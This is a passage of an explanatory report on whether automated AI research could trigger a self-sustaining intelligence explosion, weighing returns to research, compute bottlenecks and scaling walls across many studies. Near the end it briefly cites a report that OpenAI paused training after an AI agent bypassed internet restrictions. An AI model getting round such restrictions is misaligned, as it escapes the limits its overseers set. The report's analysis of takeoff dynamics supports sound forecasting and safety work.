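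### Naam's fivefold to tenfold gap

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam doubts that the self-improvement loop is anywhere near strong enough to sustain itself. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies and to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where a program can check each answer. But he doubts that autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

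Noahpinion summarises Naam's reasons. AI can still automate only short pieces of research, according to OpenAI's data, and each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Further acceleration would also take exponentially more compute and money. Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress had sped up. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* notes that some researchers doubt the result because Anthropic redacted so much of the data.

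Naam's gap, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak, is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. In their calibration, AI adds about 9% to research effort per ECI point but would need to add 15%, so the loop would have to become only about 1.7 times as strong. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, AI would add only 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, that would make research 27% to 60% more productive, far short of the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff estimated.

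A gap as large as Naam's is possible, but it requires pessimistic assumptions about both how much AI helps and how quickly ideas run out. Under Greenblatt's rule, fixing the compute for experiments cuts the gain to about 5% per point, so the loop would need to be three times as strong. If r is also 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, the gap grows to about sixfold.

The gap of 5 to 10 times also applies to today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. In the simple model, after full automation, the workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles. For the loop to remain 5 to 10 times too weak then, r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2, far below any of the estimates above. Naam is right that diminishing returns would persist under full automation, but to keep the loop that weak, they would have to be much steeper than anyone has measured in AI software.

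The estimates of r are based on human researchers, and extra copies of an AI may add less than extra people do. Naam argues in an October 2026 follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether.

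In Jones's model, this would mean a lower λ for AI than for people. Suppose doubling a human team multiplies its output by 1.6, but doubling the number of AI copies multiplies their output by only 1.2. An r of 1.4 measured on human teams would then fall to about 0.54 for AI.

This may be the best argument against carrying over the historical estimates, but the evidence for it is limited. Naam acknowledges having fewer experiments than he would like, and he extrapolates from them to as many as a billion agents. A company could also use its efficiency gains to train a smarter model instead of running more copies of the same one. Naam's results for today's models don't show how well smarter ones would divide up their work.

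### Why others expect r to stay above one

Even if r is above one today, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is presumably some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Eth and Davidson argue that there is no good reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above the first AI that can do all of AI research. Humans were simply the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and their abilities vary widely, which suggests that human intelligence is not a natural maximum.

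They also expect companies to train such an AI with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. If a person can learn to do research with so much less, there should be plenty of room for AI to learn more efficiently. This is a reasonable argument about how far away the limit is, but even if the limit is distant, each step toward it could be so hard that r is below one.

In a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the author, who has studied the theory of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources, finds it very plausible that designing machines is like playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. If an AI improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its own intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The author acknowledges that nobody knows whether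 machine design works this way, but argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion.

Eth and Davidson answer such arguments with the historical record, in which AI software has usually improved faster than research effort has grown. They also think the timing of automation matters. If r falls as methods approach their limit, the sooner AI takes over the research, the more likely r is to be above one when it does.

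The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as reported by Noahpinion, bases his case for an explosion on the abilities of automated AI researchers. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, because both reward great persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce results that a program can check. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person.

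That estimate concerns the size of the burst, not r. Even with r at 0.7, a 50-fold jump in research work would raise efficiency about 16,000-fold in 22 months before the doubling time rose back above six months. This assumes that the extra work is as useful as the existing work and that experiments keep up with it. If both assumptions hold, a takeoff doesn't require r to be above one.

The software loop might also be too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, while a wider loop is strong enough. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and another in which it expands chip production as well. According to the paper, the second is very likely to accelerate eventually. The historical returns for computing hardware, at five to seven, support this view because they are well above one. But designing and manufacturing new chips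 takes much longer than developing new software, so each round of improvement would take longer and the acceleration would start more slowly.

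## Whether automated researchers would run short of computing power

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and at first they would have to share the ones their company already had. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and no extra chips for experiments, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many tests. Progress might then speed up a lot or hardly at all, depending on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

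### Substitutes and complements

Research labour and compute are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Labour would be a good substitute for compute if researchers could work out, by thinking harder, which one of a hundred ideas deserves a test. The two are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as would happen if only a test could show which of the hundred ideas works.

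The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily labour can replace compute, just as it described how easily one research task can replace another in Tadepalli's model. If labour and compute have equal weight, the standard formula is

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, then multiplies labour by 100 and keeps compute fixed. If σ is 1, output rises to the square root of 100, or 10 times its old level. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output only about doubles, to 1 / (0.005 + 0.5).

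| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 4 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

When σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which multiplies a power of labour by a power of compute, implicitly sets σ to 1. So does the growth model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022).

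Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what automated research would need for an explosion in the strict sense if experimental compute stayed fixed. In terms of returns to research (r), their conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's weight in research (above 2 if labour and compute have equal weight) |
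| Below 1 | No value of r is high enough |

As an exception to the last row, the ceiling wouldn't prevent an explosion if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could already set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

A takeoff is possible even with a ceiling. With σ at 0.83, research could become up to 32 times as fast before the growing difficulty of finding ideas slowed it down.

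### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated that compute per employee rose 2.58% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the equal-weight formula, a hundredfold rise in labour would then raise output about 35-fold.

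But a test that was large enough to be informative for a 2016 model may be far too small for a 2024 one. So Whitfill and Wu also ran a version of the analysis that counts how many experiments nearly as large as a final training run a company can afford. Final runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't replace the experiments with labour. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

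The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimates of σ would stay the same if the ratio was wrong but constant. But if it changed over time, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

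Both results held up in several checks, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although the estimate dropped below 1, which would put a ceiling on progress.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the case where σ is 1, in which compute's weight should roughly equal its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity, and uses a broader measure of research spending. Ho and Whitfill settle on two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour, so r would have to be above 3.

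Ho and Whitfill also estimate r from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, this gives an r just under 1. Estimates based on the number of published papers are higher, but none of their central values reaches 3. They have little trust in any of these numbers. The OpenAI figures, for example, leave out academic research that the company drew on. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

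Researchers' guesses suggest a σ a little below 1. The answers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's interviews implied that 900 times as much labour (30 copies of everyone at 30 times the speed) would make algorithmic progress about 10 times as fast. In the equal-weight formula, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. These are only a few guesses about a situation nobody has seen, but they are at least about AI research at a leading company.

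### What companies spend on experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has the best available figures on how companies use their research chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Final training runs accounted for 10% of that, and the rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

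Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the cost, because failed jobs and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

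Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute cost a third as much as training, whereas in the estimate for OpenAI, everything other than final training runs cost nine times as much as those runs. Part of the difference may arise because a budget can count an experimental training run as either research or training.

Companies clearly think experiments are worth paying for at today's staffing levels, but this doesn't show how much experimentation they would need if research labour were almost free. Researchers may currently run a test because it costs less than a week spent working out the answer, and an automated researcher could do that week's thinking in an hour.

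Companies that follow the leaders offer some evidence on whether knowledge can replace experiments. If they can copy methods that already work, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* takes this as a sign that borrowed ideas don't eliminate the need for heavy spending on experiments.

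### Whether better methods pay off only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips would also limit automated researchers if the best methods show their full value only in ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that much past progress came from such methods.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others had estimated that better algorithms raised the training efficiency of language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate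 effects. Even when the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was below 100-fold.

They then compared two network designs at a range of sizes. One was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which today's language models use. The other was the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance that the models had to reach. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave these gains:

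| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute better between larger models and more training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help about equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |

Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain measured in doublings.

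Much of what looks like steady discovery may therefore come from a few discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, for a very small training run of fixed size, efficiency could have risen only 20-fold over the same period. That is just over 4 doublings, compared with almost 12 at the 2023 frontier. If the same research effort produced both gains, r for the fixed-size run would be only 37% of its frontier value. An r of 2 measured at the frontier would fall to about 0.7, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

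The exact numbers are extrapolated a long way, from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters to frontier models with many billions. LSTMs might also do better at large sizes with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs. The analysis stops in 2023, before most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning.

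Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider it conclusive that efficiency and training compute don't simply multiply, as many models of takeoff assume. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of efficiency and training compute) × training compute

With 100 units of training compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company can afford a bigger run. Until then, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms but have no way to use them.

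They might not find those algorithms. A method that helps only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Small tests can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The rule recommended too little text, which wasted more compute in larger runs. Later work traced errors in the rule partly to the small size of the models used to derive it.

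Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute kept growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. It could keep the software loop going without more compute, but nobody knows how many good small-scale methods are left to find.

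### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect compute to limit AI research often use estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. These range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to somewhere between 2 and 100 times its current speed. An estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing implies a limit of about five or six times the current speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that these values are too low for AI research.

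Most of the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automating research could change it a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster at thinking. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, possibly because businesses reorganise to make better use of the plentiful input. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years.

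His most important point is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a discovery halves the compute needed both to train a model of a given capability and to run it. The same chips can then run twice as many experiments at that level of capability and twice as many AI researchers. Since both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold between acceleration and slowdown returns to an r of 1.

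More efficient algorithms allow more experiments only if the experiments can stay at the same level of capability. Suppose instead that every useful experiment needs 1% of the compute used in the latest final training run. A company whose compute for experiments equals one final run can then run 100 experiments, and better algorithms make each one more capable without increasing that number. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of a σ near zero relies on the assumption that experiments must scale with the final run in this way.

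Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. Researchers could therefore run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because with such a σ, progress should have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder limit, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth of training runs itself produced much of the measured progress.

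Automated researchers could also learn more from smaller tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth the size of the final one can do ten times as many experiments on the same chips as those who need runs a hundredth the size. The most important capability for a takeoff might therefore be predicting the results of large runs from small ones, since AI that wrote perfect code but couldn't do this would still have to wait for chips.

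Automated researchers could also save computing power by choosing experiments better and stopping hopeless ones early. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need few large experiments. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work for progress to continue. Sceptics reply that each kind of saving eventually runs out, and that harder ideas will then need more tests than a fixed stock of chips can run.

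Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. A limit of less than 10 times today's research speed seems implausible to him, and even a limit of 30 times seems rather low. He thinks differences within this range of σ would matter little early in an explosion, though with a thousand times as much labour, the equal-weight formula makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and only 10 times as fast if it is 0.83. He sees a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

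### What each side has to show

Sceptics who think compute would stop the acceleration need to show that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and that better judgement can't make up for running too few of them. High spending on experiments isn't enough to show this. Those who expect software alone to sustain the acceleration need examples of small tests that correctly identified major advances before anyone tried them at full scale, and evidence that researchers can keep finding such advances when their compute stops growing.

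Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Checking whether the discoveries work at full scale would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some human researchers with AI agents to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A manager who expects little from extra staff alone but a lot from extra staff with extra compute believes that staff and compute are complements.

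Newer test environments make small versions of these experiments possible. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI research agent a single budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else fixed. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts. It gives an AI researcher 40 hours on one H100 chip, and the researcher chooses which experiments to run while a separate agent writes the code.

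A benchmark of coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that runs using more of their compute budget tended to score higher. Across 312 runs, the rank correlation was 0.55 when comparing runs of the same agent and model. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent whose search is going well may keep going. Tests this small can't show whether a method would work in a frontier training run.

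Company budgets could provide evidence at the right scale. As AI labour gets cheaper, the share of research spending that goes to experiments should grow if labour and experiments are complements, while the share that goes to running AI researchers should grow if they are substitutes. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models grew a hundredfold, which fits substitution, but this may only reflect how recently those models became useful. OpenAI did not report the share itself, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what any AI company spends on running models for research.

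## Whether a sudden scaling wall could prevent takeoff

AI companies have increased their compute several-fold a year, and much of the progress towards automated research has depended on that growth. Scaling could hit a wall if companies couldn't get more compute, ran out of data, or found that extra compute no longer made models better. The effect on a takeoff would depend on the kind of wall and on whether AI progress could by then accelerate without more compute.

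### How long compute can keep growing

For Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), researchers examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, a jump comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

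| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several data centres | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays within the calculation | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Each training step has to wait for the one before it, so at some point extra chips can't make a run finish sooner. That limit is well beyond the trend. The ranges for power, chips and data all include the 10,000-fold target, so any of them could stop the trend, but none clearly would. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. At the time, chip production depended on the supply of fast memory and on the factories that package it with the processor.

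Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, also concludes that the trend can probably continue until 2030. It adds that a chip shortage wouldn't immediately stop training runs from growing, because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Raising that share to 10% would allow another year of fourfold growth.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is less optimistic about a company's total stock of chips. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably pay for a tenfold one, wait to see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Larger steps also take longer to build:

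| What the company needs | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

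Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of delay. Epoch AI estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2030 on the existing trend but around 2035 with the longer delays.

This slowdown hasn't yet reached the leading companies. The lead-time analysis put OpenAI's compute growth at 2.2-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists OpenAI's compute spending as growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

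The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 3.5-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in about four years. This calculation is rough, partly because it treats spending as computing power, but it suggests that the companies' compute growth will have to slow to the pace of chip production by about 2030, even if nothing goes wrong.

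Chip production could also speed up. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and that customers were asking for more. Power may be harder to find. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. So far, power shortages haven't stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

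Shortages of power and chips would probably slow growth over several years, but funding could run out much faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that this spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, companies have to draw on savings or outside money to keep expanding, and many projects could stop within months if investors lost confidence.

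Demand for AI gives investors a reason to keep funding it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold on the imperfect measures available. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that compute prices rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after historically falling about 30% a year. The shortage helps finance new chips, but it also makes research more expensive, because chips used for experiments could be serving paying customers instead.

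### Whether data will run out

Text written by people is the resource closest to running out. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of it were public, and that the training sets of frontier language models were growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, companies could use up the public supply before 2030, and plausibly before 2027.

Images, video and audio could increase the supply of training data tenfold or more, though only if training on them improves valuable skills as much as training on text does. AI models can also generate their own training data when a program can check their answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started training with tens of millions of tokens of checkable problems from people and produced trillions of tokens while trying to solve them.

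A data wall would mainly slow AI's progress on work whose results a program can't easily check. There is also early evidence that a model training on its own output mostly gets better at things it could already do. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI excellent at engineering but slow to develop research taste, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

### The "wall" of late 2024

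In late 2024, journalists reported that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller improvements than researchers at leading companies had expected. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes him, argued that it was premature to declare scaling dead.

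The public evidence mostly supports the essay. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 were the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, and Epoch AI found that their benchmark scores were broadly in line with that compute. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on a test of PhD-level science questions, where a tenfold increase in compute had recently added about 14%. Epoch AI also found little public evidence of a breakdown in the scaling laws, which are formulas for how much better a model predicts text when it gets more training compute. The researchers whom the journalists quoted may still have been right that the new models were disappointing in ways that benchmarks did not measure.

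Companies then put more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before answering. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024, when people were already saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Larger models also seem to have returned. Todd infers from the price of Claude Mythos Preview that it may be about five times as large as the model before it. On Anthropic's own index, it made about six months' worth of progress in two months, although Todd warns that Anthropic may not be able to repeat such a large increase in compute.

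When one method slowed down in 2024, reinforcement learning took over and progress continued. It would be risky to count on this happening again, because reinforcement learning was unusually easy to scale up. It had used so little compute that companies could increase the amount enormously at almost no extra cost.

### Why reinforcement learning gets expensive

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by only 9%, but repeating that step soon becomes expensive:

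| Compute for reinforcement learning | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 1.09 times |
| From 10 to 100 | 1.8 times |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 9.2 times |

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned in 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning could keep growing tenfold every few months only for a short time, perhaps less than a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, or about fourfold a year. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

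Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the gains from reinforcement learning will slow sharply. He estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes either about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or 100 times as much compute for the trained model when it answers questions.

Ord then estimates what another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would cost. Each GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last, which he considers roughly equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold. Ord thinks companies had already achieved this by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much.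 For xAI, that would mean building five new data centres for every chip in its existing one.

Ord's forecast is less dramatic than these numbers. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expected slight slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining. Another tenfold increase seemed affordable, since GPT-4.5 had already used ten times the usual pretraining compute. He guessed that scaling might be about half as important after that. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that the horizon doubling time would return from 3.5 months to 7 months in 2026 or 2027.

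Growth in time horizons had not slowed that much by November 2026, when METR's update still showed them doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. This doesn't refute Ord, who expected most of the slowing from 2027. He also warned that METR's benchmark could fail to show the slowdown, because companies can keep raising scores by spending more on inference for each task.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a limit that buying more compute can't remove. The paper fits S-shaped curves to the results of reinforcement learning experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. On such a curve, each increase in compute eventually adds less than the one before, and performance levels off at a ceiling. To get past that ceiling, a company would need a better training recipe or a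 better set of problems.

The weakest part of the case for a slowdown is its assumption that algorithms stay the same. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* responds that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold. Together they would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. But if many of the best methods help only in larger training runs, algorithms might not keep improving threefold a year once those runs stopped growing.

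### What a wall would do to the loop

If compute stopped growing today, AI progress would probably slow. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the core loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Growth in chips and staff has made up the difference.

Suppose returns to research are 1, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. With a loop strength of 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, so the next doubling takes about a third longer. If the first doubling took 8 months, the next four would take about 10.5, 14, 18 and 24 months. Efficiency would rise 32-fold in just over six years, compared with a little over three years if every doubling took 8 months. Models would also no longer improve through larger training runs.

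Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect progress to depend even more on compute. They assume that the amount of compute for experiments, and not the supply of researchers, determines how fast algorithms improve. Since both compute and time horizons have grown at steady exponential rates, they derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

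If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. This holds only if a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

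They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay AI reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success by seven years.

Those dates start from the older trend, in which horizons doubled about every seven months. At four months per doubling, a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would grow to a month by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown began. The same slowdown could delay a milestone by years or not at all, depending on how fast horizons grow before it starts. The rule also can't show whether a wall would prevent a takeoff, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that software alone can't cause one.

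If the self-improvement loop could already sustain itself, software progress would keep accelerating on the company's existing chips. Even a collapse in investment wouldn't destroy those chips, although a bankrupt company might have to sell them.

However, a loop that seems strong enough while compute is growing may be too weak when growth stops. If the core loop has a strength of 0.9 and the revenue loop adds 0.3, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. A wall that keeps companies from buying more chips removes the 0.3, and the acceleration fades. The core loop could also weaken if automated researchers needed ever larger experiments. A company would therefore need to know how its loop performs on a fixed stock of chips before concluding that a compute wall no longer mattered.

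A limit on what current methods can achieve would be more serious, because it would stop the gains from both software and compute. Better algorithms help partly by making each training run effectively larger. If larger runs no longer produce better models, a tenfold gain in efficiency only lets the company build the same model for a tenth of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could then keep accelerating while capabilities did not. The company could run more copies of the same model and finish routine research sooner.

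If scaling hit a wall, further capability gains would depend on finding a new method. If AI could already do most research by then, a huge automated workforce could join the search. If the wall came at today's level of capability, people would have to do much more of the searching themselves.

Companies and governments could also halt progress by choice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause the following month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). People can lift a pause at any time, and chips and research ideas may accumulate during it, so progress could be faster afterwards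 than before. A deliberate halt could still stop even a self-sustaining loop if every company capable of running one took part. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory limits could also substantially slow the use of AI in research after the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

### How long a wall would delay a takeoff

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI had a 16-hour time horizon in spring 2026 and takeoff begins when that horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one work year. The horizon would need to double about seven times. If each doubling took four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 28 months, in late summer 2028.

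Now suppose that a wall arrives after one year. By then the horizon has doubled three times, to 128 hours. If each later doubling takes 12 months, the remaining four take four years, and AI reaches the threshold in spring 2031, about five years after the start. The delay depends heavily on when the wall arrives:

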